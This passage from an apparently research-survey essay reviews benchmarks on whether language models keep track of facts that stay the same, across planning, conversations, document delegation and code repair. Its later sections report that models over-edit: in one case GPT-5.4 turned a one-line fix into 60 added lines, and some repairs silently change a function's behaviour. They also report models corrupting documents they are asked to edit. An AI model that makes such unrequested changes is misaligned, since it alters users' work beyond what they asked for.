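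The grading also differed, because people graded the written answers with indirect effects and Llama 3.1 70B graded those without. Handa and colleagues show a case where Llama missed that an answer had left out a robot's location. The human graders may have been stricter, which would explain part of the drop.

### Did the models keep too much or too little?

These scores don't separate facts that stayed the same from facts that changed. The closest comparison is a breakdown of the true/false results without the added rules, by type of property. As the number of actions increased from one to 19, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.8% on static properties, which no action can change, and rose from 81.3% to 90.2% on properties that actions change directly. It fell from 82.8% to 74.4% on properties that depend on other properties.

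A static property, such as a road between two towns, never changes, so a model can get it right by knowing that roads don't move. The other groups mix values that changed with values that could have changed but didn't. Handa and colleagues report that models do worse on static properties as sequences get longer, perhaps because no action mentions them, which would be the simplest kind of persistence error. But in these figures the decline is tiny for GPT-4o and within the margin of error for both untrained Llama models.

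In one published answer, GPT-4o gets the basic facts right but fails to work out what follows from them. Seven blocks stand in two stacks, and the hand moves b3 from the top of a stack to the table. GPT-4o gives the correct position of every block, including the six that didn't move. It then describes b4 and b6 as clear, although its own list puts another block on each of them, and concludes that both are stable, paintable and on display. These two mistakes lead to six more, and the answer contains only one other false statement.

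o1-preview made a different kind of mistake in a problem where someone removes b9 from b8. According to the rules, the hand is now holding b9, so nobody can paint anything. The model assumed that b9 had gone onto the table and that the hand was still empty. It also called b7 clear because there were "no blocks explicitly on top of it after the action". The opening description puts b1 on b7, and nobody moved b1. The model treated a fact as no longer true because the text hadn't repeated it, which is the reverse of an inertia default. Its final answer also left out every statement about which block rests on which. This is only one answer, so it can't show how often o1-preview reasons this way.

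*ProRAC* also describes the opposite error, in which a model keeps a fact that should have changed. When the hand lifts one block off another and puts it on the table, a model may correctly mark the moved block as clear but fail to mark the block that was underneath as clear too. *ProRAC* doesn't count these errors, so we can't tell whether models more often keep facts that should change or drop facts that should stay.

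*ProRAC* also found wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key. In one question, the key marks a sequence of actions as possible even though it requires a hoist to drop a crate it isn't holding. *ProRAC* corrected the errors it found but didn't check every question, so small differences in the benchmark's scores mean little.

*ProRAC* proposes calling the model once per action and having it return the state of every object each time. Without the added indirect effects, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on effects in the Mystery world from 45.5% to 91.3%, but its accuracy on state tracking in Visitall fell from 80% to 53.3%. The initial state in Visitall lists every connection between places, and *ProRAC* suggests that so much information makes it hard for the model to extract and update the relevant parts.

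### Changes in long conversations

GPT-4o and o1-preview are both from 2024, and *ProRAC* didn't report results on the questions with indirect effects. So the evidence on newer models has to come from tests set in conversations rather than planning problems.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, study cases where a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In their main example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The assistant should then stop recommending the bike, at least for now, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling. Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict, which is an indirect effect in the sense used here. They also include simpler conflicts about a single fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions signing a lease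 and setting up utilities in Portland.

*STALE* places 400 scenarios in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions for each scenario. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that it does, by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third just asks for a commuting plan.

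The systems tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and tools that manage an assistant's memory. The best system was right 55.2% of the time overall. Models often accepted a false assumption in the user's question, and often found the new information but failed to act on it.

All 400 scenarios contain a conflict, so the test can detect models that hold on to old information too long but not models that doubt it too readily. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. This is meant to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday, so a model could reasonably keep the old belief.

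### When only time passes

A fact can go out of date even if nobody mentions an event. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the term "exogenous events" for changes that the agent doesn't cause, and note that the agent doesn't know in advance when they will occur. A share price from this morning is probably wrong by now, but a published specification is probably still right. An inertia default for the real world therefore has to account for how long different kinds of fact usually last.

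*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents recognise changes that nobody states. In each of its 1,864 conversations, an agent has already used a tool to look something up or change something, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can rely on the earlier result or use the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged which the agent should do, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

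score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the agent checks + share of "answer directly" cases in which it answers)

An agent that always trusts the earlier result scores 50%, and so does one that always checks again. Trusting earlier results too much or too little lowers the score, so it measures this trade-off better than the score in *STALE*.

With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as random guessing, as expected, because the three versions of a conversation differ only in their timestamps. A model can't tell from the order of the messages whether a minute or a month has passed between them. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving a model the elapsed time separately, outside the visible prompt.

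Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents assume by default that the situation hasn't changed, but they also describe the opposite mistake, in which an agent repeats a search for a stable fact such as the radius of the Earth. An agent that checks again may still believe the old value and just be cautious, so this isn't quite a persistence error. Still, the two kinds of mistake suggest that the agents are bad at judging how long facts stay true, rather than simply too trusting of old ones. Prompt instructions helped most models only a little, while further training on such cases was more promising.

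### Missing knowledge or a faulty default?

One objection is that failures like these show only that a model doesn't know about particular effects. A model that doesn't know where bark scorpions live has no reason to conclude that the user has moved when one turns up in a boot, so under an inertia default it should keep its old belief. Similarly, the STRIPS program that left the spoon on the table when the cup moved had a sound default but an incomplete description of the action.

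This is a good objection to treating update errors as evidence against a default, but it applies less well to *ActionReasoningBench*, where the rules are in the prompt. Those rules were enough for GPT-4o to work out that a block with another block on it isn't clear. Handa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o overlooked the rules they had added because it had memorised the effects of actions in the original planning problems, which are public. That may explain the answers that never mention the added properties, but not the answer about b4 and b6, which mentions them and gets them wrong.

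The objection also doesn't easily explain some of the failures in *STALE*. Current models surely encode the fact that people with a broken leg don't cycle to work. If a model finds the remark about the leg and still plans a bike ride, it probably has this knowledge but didn't use it.

Missing knowledge explains persistence errors less well than it explains other kinds of error. A model can keep b1 on b7 without knowing anything about an action's effects, so o1-preview's mistake there is some evidence that it doesn't reliably assume by default that things stay the same, though it is only one answer.

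To separate the two explanations, a tester could first ask the model whether things inside a box move when the box does, and continue only if it answers yes. The tester could then tell the story and ask for the ball's location and colour. If the model answers that the ball is still in the hall, it has failed to apply the rule it just confirmed. If it gives the new location but can no longer give the colour, it has lost a fact that the move didn't change. *STALE* comes close to the first half of this test by asking several questions about the same change, and Cheng and colleagues include cases of both kinds, but neither combines a check of the model's knowledge with questions about matched facts, some that an event changes and some that the same event doesn't.

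## Can models verify a plan by following its effects?

Before a robot or software agent carries out a plan, someone should verify the plan by checking that each step will be possible when its turn comes. A step often depends on a fact that no earlier step mentions, so the checker has to work out which facts have stayed the same. A mistake about such a fact can lead the checker to approve an impossible plan or reject a workable one.

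### Checking a plan of four steps

If each action has preconditions, a delete list and an add list, as in STRIPS, the procedure is short:

```
state = initial state
for each action in the plan:
    if a precondition is not in the state: reject the plan
    state = (state − delete list) ∪ add list
if every goal fact is in the state: accept, otherwise reject
```

Facts that are on neither list carry over to the next state.

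*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the blocks world with four actions. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one from another block. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and a block must be clear (have nothing on top of it) before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

Suppose A is on B, while B and C are on the table. The goal is to have B on C, and the plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack B on C.

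| Step | What must hold | What made it true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack A from B | hand empty, A clear, A on B | all true at the start |
| 2. Put A down | hand holding A | step 1 |
| 3. Pick up B | hand empty, B clear, B on the table | step 2, step 1, true at the start |
| 4. Stack B on C | hand holding B, C clear | step 3, true at the start |

The plan works. Step 4 needs C to be clear, which was true at the start and isn't mentioned in any earlier step. To accept the plan, the checker has to assume that C stayed clear through the first three actions. But it can't carry the whole initial state forward unchanged, because it would then reject the plan at step 2, where the hand has to be holding A.

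Now put a block D on C at the start and leave the plan as it was. Steps 1 to 3 still work, since none of them involves C. Step 4 fails because C isn't clear. The wording of the plan is identical in the two cases, so a model that judges only whether the steps sound sensible will give the same verdict on both. (To repair the plan, one could unstack D and put it down before picking up B.)

One step of the plan can also make a later step fail. If we take D away again, but stack A on C in step 2 instead of putting it on the table, step 4 fails again because C, which was clear at the start, no longer is.

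### Why a verdict doesn't reveal its cause

A model can reach a wrong verdict even if it has the state right, by overlooking something that an action needs. This is a missed precondition. Otherwise, the model has the state wrong, through an update error or a persistence error. The three versions of the plan help to separate these causes:

| Version | Is C clear before step 4? | Correct verdict | Possible causes of a mistake about C |
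|---|---|---|---|
| C clear at the start, nothing put on it | yes | accept | persistence error |
| D on C from the start | no | reject | missed precondition or persistence error |
| A stacked on C in step 2 | no | reject | missed precondition or update error |

A tester can settle the remaining doubt by asking the model whether C is clear just before step 4. If the model correctly answers no but still accepts the plan, it has missed the precondition. If it answers yes, it has tracked the state incorrectly.

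Valmeekam and colleagues used a related method to study why GPT-4's plans failed, checking them again under easier rules. In one version, actions never make anything false. The plan that stacks A on C would pass under this rule because C would stay clear, but the plan with D on C would still fail. A plan that passes only under this rule relies on a fact that an earlier step made false, as we would expect from an update error. In another version, actions have no preconditions.

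Many of GPT-4's plans failed even under rules that made every step possible and kept anything from becoming false. Under those rules, a plan made of legal actions can fail only if the goal has a part that no step achieves. Losing track of the state therefore can't fully explain GPT-4's bad plans.

### PlanBench: verdicts with reasons

PlanBench tests verification directly. The prompt contains the rules and three solved examples: a plan that works, one that runs but doesn't reach the goal, and one with an impossible step. The model then judges a new plan. If it rejects the plan, it must name either the first impossible action and a precondition that fails, or a part of the goal that the plan doesn't achieve.

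A separate task tests execution. The model reads an initial state and a sequence of actions, all of them possible, and writes out the resulting state.

| Correct out of 600 | Verification | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 72 (12%) | 4 (under 1%) |
| GPT-4 | 352 (59%) | 191 (32%) |

These are early models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's 59% is better than it looks, because correctly guessing "no" earns no credit without a correct reason.

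GPT-4 verified plans correctly more often than it predicted states correctly. This can happen because checking a plan requires only the facts that the preconditions and the goal refer to, whereas a predicted state is wrong if any fact in it is wrong. The execution prompt also had only one solved example, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

When a model rejects a plan that works (a false rejection), the reason that PlanBench's prompt requires can reveal the cause. Rejecting the original blocks plan because C isn't clear is a persistence error, while rejecting it because the hand isn't holding B is an update error. When a model approves a plan that doesn't work (a false acceptance), it gives no reason, so the error could have any of the three causes. The published results give only totals that combine false acceptances and false rejections.

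### ACPBench: one action at a time

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into seven skills and tests each with yes/no and four-way multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 13 worlds, including the blocks world. The two skills relevant here are progression, which is working out what one action changes, and validation, which is judging a whole plan.

The progression questions draw on four groups of facts. For the action of unstacking A from B, they might include:

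| Fact | Before | After | A wrong answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is on the table | true | true | a persistence error |
| A is on B | true | false | an update error |
| B is clear | false | true | an update error |
| B is on C | false | false | a persistence error |

This is a good design for studying persistence because it covers both true facts that stay true and false facts that stay false. Unfortunately, the published accuracy combines all four groups.

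The multiple-choice validation questions offer four verdicts: the plan contains a malformed action, it contains an impossible one, it runs but misses the goal, or it works. With two solved examples and written reasoning, the strongest models of 2024 scored as follows:

| Share correct | Progression, yes/no | Progression, multiple choice | Validation, yes/no | Validation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
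| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 94% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 62% | 54% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 96% | 90% | 63% |

All three models were good at judging the effects of a single action but much worse at choosing the right verdict on a plan. Some of this difference may come from the wording of the verdicts. In the benchmark, a plan is "not valid" only if it contains a malformed action, but in ordinary English a plan with an impossible step isn't valid either. The comparison between models also favours o1-preview, which had no limit on output length, while the others were limited to 1,024 tokens.

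### ACPBench Hard: writing the answer out

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) makes the questions open-ended, because a planner has to produce answers rather than pick them from a list. For progression, the model lists the facts that an action makes true and those it makes false. In one example, four packages and a truck are at the same location, and someone loads package p3 into the truck. The correct answer is that p3 is now in the truck and no longer at the location.

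This is state-difference prediction, but a model can still make a persistence error by listing a change that didn't happen, such as another package leaving the location. Leaving out a change that did happen is an update error. An answer counts only if both lists are exactly right, which is sometimes too strict, because a model that lists an already true fact as becoming true gets no credit even though applying its lists would give the correct next state.

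To test validation, Kokel and colleagues took a working plan, replaced one action with an impossible one and asked for the position of the first impossible action. Every plan has a fault, so the test can't measure how often a model rejects a good plan. But a position that is too early shows that the model rejected a step that works, and one that is too late shows that it accepted an impossible step. The score counts both as wrong without distinguishing them.

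The tasks differ in how much they can reveal about a mistake:

| Task | What the model returns | Missed precondition or wrong state? | Update error or persistence error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench verification | verdict, with a reason if it rejects | can't tell after a false acceptance | can tell after a false rejection |
| PlanBench execution | full state | doesn't test preconditions | can tell, except for facts that change and change back |
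| ACPBench progression | yes/no or a choice | doesn't test preconditions | can tell |
| ACPBench validation | verdict | can't tell | can't tell |
| ACPBench Hard progression | lists of changes | doesn't test preconditions | can tell |
| ACPBench Hard validation | position of a step | can't tell | can't tell |

No single task separates all three causes, but a tester could separate them by combining two tasks. The tester could ask for a verdict on the plan, then ask for the state just before the step that the model got wrong. PlanBench has both kinds of question, but its execution task uses only sequences in which every action is possible.

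### What reasoning models changed

On ACPBench Hard, o1-preview reached 89% on progression but at most 66% on validation, where the smaller o1-mini reached 78%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Qwen3.5-27B, which is newer and much smaller than o1-preview, got 93.1% of the validation questions right when it reasoned in writing. They didn't test the latest proprietary systems, which may score higher.

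The same model got only 76.2% of the progression questions right, which is odd because validation seems to require progression at every step. If the model had a 76.2% chance of getting each action's effects exactly right, independently of the others, it would have the correct state after five actions only 26% of the time. So it probably finds faults without tracking the whole state perfectly. It may track only the facts that the next steps need. It may also detect actions that look out of place, since the benchmark creates faults by replacing an action in a plan that made sense. Strict scoring of the lists may also make progression look harder than it is.

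The answer format affects accuracy more for progression than for validation. On progression, the models that Huang and colleagues compared averaged 46% when they had to write the lists and about 85% on yes/no questions. For validation, the figures were about 46% and 71%. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right, but that alone can't explain why the gap is wider for progression.

Huang and colleagues also used a statistical method from educational testing to see which skills go together. Progression, validation and listing the possible actions mostly depended on one underlying ability, which improved with model size and written reasoning. Recognising facts that can never come true depended more on another ability, which hardly improved. This suggests that following a plan's effects is among the parts of planning that improve as models advance. But Qwen3.5-27B still listed all the possible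 actions correctly only 39.2% of the time.

Reasoning models still write plans with impossible steps. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gave models planning problems with extra conditions, such as a door that must stay locked. In one problem, o3's plan began with picking up a box that the agent wasn't facing. This was the first step, so o3 can't have lost track of an earlier change. It must have missed the precondition or misread the initial state.

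In the same problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the agent go to a door and drop the box there, although the agent can only drop something if the space in front of it is empty. Mantenoglou and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost track of the state. If so, it was more likely an update error than a persistence error, because the agent had only just turned to face the door. But Claude may also have known where the agent was and missed the precondition, and we can't tell which happened from the plan alone.

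### Can a model check its own plans?

If a model often writes bad plans, one could ask it to check each plan and try again when it finds a fault. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) cites earlier research that found such self-critique doesn't reliably fix the failures. One plausible reason is that the model may repeat its mistake when it checks the plan. For example, if it overlooks block D while writing a plan, it may overlook D again while checking it.

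The usefulness of a checker depends on its two kinds of error and on how many of the plans are good. Let v be the share of plans that work, a the share of working plans that the checker accepts, and f the share of bad plans that it accepts by mistake. Then

share of accepted plans that work = v·a / (v·a + (1 − v)·f)

GPT-4's plans worked 34.3% of the time in PlanBench's blocks world. Suppose a checker accepted 90% of the working plans and 30% of the bad ones. About 61% of the accepted plans would then work. If it accepted 60% of the bad ones, only 44% would work, not much better than with no checker. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show why false acceptances matter so much when most plans are bad. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker here, since one that rejected every plan would be right 65.7% of the time.

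Some systems check plans without tracking the state. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model goes through a household robot's plan one action at a time, looking at up to five actions on either side. It can move an action, remove it or add a missing one before it. In a plan for making tea, the method removes a second "pour tea" and adds a step for the tea bag. This can catch steps that look wrong next to their neighbours, but it could miss a problem caused by a much earlier action, because the system doesn't carry a state from one action to the next.

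### Why VAL doesn't have this difficulty

VAL is a program that checks plans against a formal description of the actions. Valmeekam and colleagues used it to check the plans that models wrote for PlanBench. For the blocks plan, VAL determines whether C is still clear by updating the state with the same rule as STRIPS. None of the first three action descriptions removes "C is clear", so the fact stays in the state. If D is on C, that fact was never in the state, so the last step fails. VAL can also report what went wrong, such as an unmet precondition or a missed goal.

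The program only compares symbols, so their names don't affect its result, but names affect models much more. PlanBench includes a version of the blocks world with misleading names, in which "attack" means picking up a block and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. Models are still told what each action requires and what it makes true or false. GPT-4 wrote correct plans for 34.3% of problems with the original names, 4.3% with the misleading names, and 2% with random ones.

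Debnath and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2026. As they went from renaming none of the words for properties and relations to renaming all of them, the share of valid plans in the blocks world fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Like the effect of wording in StateBench, this is only weak evidence against a general inertia default, because unfamiliar names also make it harder to read the rules and search for a plan.

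VAL can also help to train a model. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on plans from ten worlds, then rewarded a version of it according to VAL's verdicts. A working plan earned 1 point, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition lost 0.1. With ordinary training alone, the model solved 82.9% of problems in the familiar worlds. The rewards made training more efficient, but none of the trained versions solved any problems in two unfamiliar worlds. The model evidently hadn't learned a general method of planning, though these results don't show whether it could follow the effects of a plan that someone else had written.

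Training on the separate skills carried over better. Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ACPBench questions from eight worlds and tested it on the other five. In those five, its accuracy rose from 28% to 82% on multiple-choice progression questions and from 26% to 54% on validation questions. In the eight training worlds, it reached 94% and 88%. The model had therefore learned something about the effects of actions that applied to new worlds, but it still judged whole plans much better in familiar ones.

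Like the STRIPS program, VAL needs someone to describe the actions correctly, and much of the difficulty returns when a language model does this. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program that encodes each problem and works through its possible states. With this method, the model's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.4% on validation and from 76.2% to 13.1% on progression. The method was needlessly hard for these two tasks, because exploring all the possible states is more work than checking one plan. Across all eight tasks, the programs explored the states correctly on 325 of the 1,040 questions, and they answered all 325 correctly.

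## Do models leave the rest of a document alone when they edit it?

Suppose a contract says that a supplier will deliver on 3 May, and someone asks a language model to change the date to 10 May. If asked, the model will probably answer correctly that this doesn't affect the clause on late payment. But if it makes the edit by writing out the whole contract again, it may still drop or reword a line in that clause.

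Predicting what an action leaves unchanged is a different ability from making an edit that leaves the rest of a document unchanged. Unlike a wrong prediction, which is a false description of the world, a wrong edit changes the document itself. For example, if a model changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a contract's payment clause while editing another clause, the contract now gives the customer 60 days to pay.

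The model may miscopy the payment clause, or it may "improve" it without being asked, which researchers call over-editing. A test that only measures how much the document has changed will count both, along with any mistakes in the edit the user requested.

### Making an edit and then undoing it

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests repeated editing with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten editing tasks. It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related documents that the tasks don't require.

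Each task has two instructions, one to edit a document and one to reverse that edit. A model that follows both perfectly will recover the original document, so the researchers can score the result against the original without writing a reference answer for each edit.

One environment uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction asks the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second asks it to merge the files back into one ledger in order of date. Here is how that might go with three invented entries:

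```
original            after the split       after the merge

3 May pizza    40   food file:            3 May pizza    40
5 May stickers 25     3 May pizza    40   5 May stickers 52
8 May juice    12     8 May juice    12   8 May juice    12
                    printing file:
                      5 May stickers 52
```

The model reversed the digits of the 25 when it split the ledger, and the merge preserved the mistake. The researchers can detect that an amount is wrong by comparing the first and last columns, but they can't tell which step caused it. They would probably miss some other mistakes. For example, if the model had put the juice in the printing file, the merge could still have returned it to its correct place.

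The benchmark chains ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current documents and one instruction, then writes out the edited files. It never sees the earlier versions, so after the first round trip it cannot know that the stickers cost 25. Even if it preserves everything perfectly from then on, it will keep the wrong price of 52.

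The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity, expressed here as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate measure for each domain. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't, so the test measures whether the content persists rather than the exact wording.

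### How much was left after 20 interactions?

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and all of them lost more content as the interactions continued. The table shows six of them.

| Score after | 2 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
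| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and the 19 models together lost about half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have been misleading. These models' newer successors may do much better. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and those two models are only 16 months apart.

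The averages also hide large differences between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain for which most models were ready (17 of the 19).

Most of the content lost from individual documents disappeared in a few large drops, although the decline in the table looks smooth. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for more than 80% of the loss for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. This pattern suggests that some edits went badly wrong as a whole, since miscopying a line here and there should have degraded the documents more gradually.

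GPT-5.4 also did less damage when it repeated a single pair of instructions for all ten round trips, ending at 87.1 compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. (This experiment used one environment per domain, so the second figure differs from the one in the table.) The gap suggests that much of the loss depends on which edits the model is asked to make, since a fixed risk of copying errors in each rewrite should have done about as much damage in both cases.

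### Bigger documents, distractors and tools

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| No distractors | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment with five domains and no distractors. The score is roughly the proportion of content that survives, so it wouldn't fall just because a longer document has more entries to get wrong. GPT-5.4 must have made more errors per entry when the document was longer.

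Distractors barely affected scores at first but lowered them by about six points by the end. Tests with a single edit would therefore miss most of this effect.

Tools made the results worse, lowering the final scores of the four models tested with them by about six points on average. The models could read, write and delete files and run Python code, so in principle they could have changed a few lines and left the rest of the file alone. But the tool for writing files replaced the whole file, and there was no dedicated tool for search and replace. In 49% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the files out itself instead of using code to edit them, and GPT-4.1 did so in 75%. Working with tools also required the models to process two to five times as much input.

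Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) cautions that this simple set-up doesn't represent production systems, which can add verification and specialised tools. It also describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get their tasks done. The tools experiment is therefore weak evidence about editors designed for targeted changes.

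### Lost content and altered content

A user may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but a wrong amount is harder to spot. To separate the two kinds of damage, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or ingredients, in 38 domains where this made sense:

coverage = min(elements now / elements originally, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

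Suppose a model edits a ledger of 100 entries, returns only 95 of them, and scores 80%. Coverage is 95%, so deleted entries account for five points of the loss and corrupted entries for the other 15.

Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weaker models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest was altered content. This method somewhat underestimates deletion, because an invented entry can replace a lost one without changing the count. But when the researchers labelled individual failures, alteration was still more common than deletion, which accounted for 28–43% of failures depending on the model.

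Content can still end up altered because an edit failed. If someone asks a model to convert every dollar amount in a ledger to euros and back, a wrong exchange rate will corrupt every amount, even though the model was supposed to change all of them.

### Why the score can't isolate untouched text

The main limitation of DELEGATE-52 is that its edits change much of the document. This was deliberate, since an edit that only added a paragraph would be trivial to undo. But the score combines failed edits with damage to text that should have stayed the same, so the score doesn't show how much of the 25% loss comes from each.

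A model that ignored every instruction and returned the document unchanged would score 100 on DELEGATE-52, whereas repeating the initial state scores poorly on Grid-Bench. To check whether models were doing this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps. By its judgments, the models carried out at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but attempted only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so DELEGATE-52 scores may overstate how well the models edit.

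A more precise test could use the same documents but separately score the fields that should stay the same after each step, to show how often a model changes something it wasn't asked to change. For example, splitting the ledger moves every entry to a new file but shouldn't alter any date, description or amount. Converting the amounts to euros shouldn't alter the dates or descriptions.

Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) make this separation for Word documents in *WordInferBench*. They reset the formatting of one object, such as a table or a header, and ask an agent to restore it. One check compares the object's formatting with the original, and an independent check does the same for the other objects. Even when the instruction listed every change, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, restored the object completely in only 62.9% of tasks. People working by hand managed 50.0%. The 62.9%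 covers only the requested changes, so failed edits alone can evidently lower a score that combines both checks a good deal.

### When a one-line repair becomes 60 lines

Computer code makes it easier to define what an edit should leave alone. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) introduced one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to fix them. Because they had introduced the bugs, they knew a minimal repair for each function. Half of these repairs changed a single token, and none affected more than two lines.

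They measured over-editing by comparing the size of the model's edit with the size of the minimal one:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the buggy function, M is the model's version, and G is the minimal repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one, a model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Zhu and colleagues ignored comments and formatting, and calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the function's tests.

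In one example, the repair required changing only one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version both passed the same five tests, so a benchmark that measured only whether the code worked would have rated them equally.

Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function. Strong models differed widely. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning reached 0.299, more than four times the figure for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning didn't reliably reduce over-editing, and the difficulty of the bugs didn't fully explain it. Among the bugs that led to the most over-editing, models fixed mistakes in the bounds of a list slice most often, but they also made the largest unnecessary changes there, with an excess of 0.353.

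Zhu and colleagues then repeated the requests with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

This is close to the clean test that Grid-Bench lacks, which would give models the same task with and without an instruction to keep the rest the same. The models preserved more of the code when told to, so at least part of the over-editing wasn't due to an inability to copy. But two thirds of the average excess remained even with the instruction.

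Not all of these extra edits show that models lose track of unchanged facts. Among 530 repairs with an especially large excess, 64% added general checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task in a new way instead of repairing the existing code. A programmer who knew exactly what the old code did might make the same changes. One reviewer checked 100 large repairs and judged that 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes. More worryingly, 35% of the 530 repairs changed what the function returned or changed its behaviour in some other way. The tests didn't detect these changes, but other code may depend on the old behaviour.

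Whether something "stayed the same" therefore depends on what counts as a fact about the document. A rewritten function that behaves identically keeps everything its users rely on but little of its text. The token measure would count replacing "200 g" with "0.2 kg" as a change, but DELEGATE-52 would ignore it.

### Training models to change less

The training reward may be part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to repair functions. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, its repairs of new kinds of bug had an average excess of 0.189. When they also lowered the reward for larger unnecessary edits, the average excess was 0.050, and slightly more of its repairs worked (78.2% compared with 73.5%).

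Training a copy of the model to imitate minimal repairs worked less well. That copy fixed 93.2% of bugs of familiar kinds but only 45.8% of bugs of new kinds. The version trained with rewards also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in Java, a language its training didn't include. It fixed only about 7% of those bugs, roughly the same share as before the training.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *HyperEdit* that models often change parts of a text that should stay the same when they follow editing instructions. To address this, *HyperEdit* concentrates the training signal on the parts that the edit changes.

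### When leaving the rest alone is wrong

An editor that always makes the smallest possible change will sometimes leave a document inconsistent. Suppose a paper describes a dataset of 215 documents as "medium-scale", and the author corrects the number to 80. The description is now out of date, even though nobody asked to change it. This is an indirect effect, just as moving a box also moves the ball inside it.

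*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests such cases with artificial research papers. Each sentence is labeled as stating the edited fact, depending on that fact, or being unrelated and therefore meant to stay unchanged. Kruthof measures the share of dependent sentences that the editor updates correctly and the share of unrelated sentences that it harms, called the collateral damage rate.

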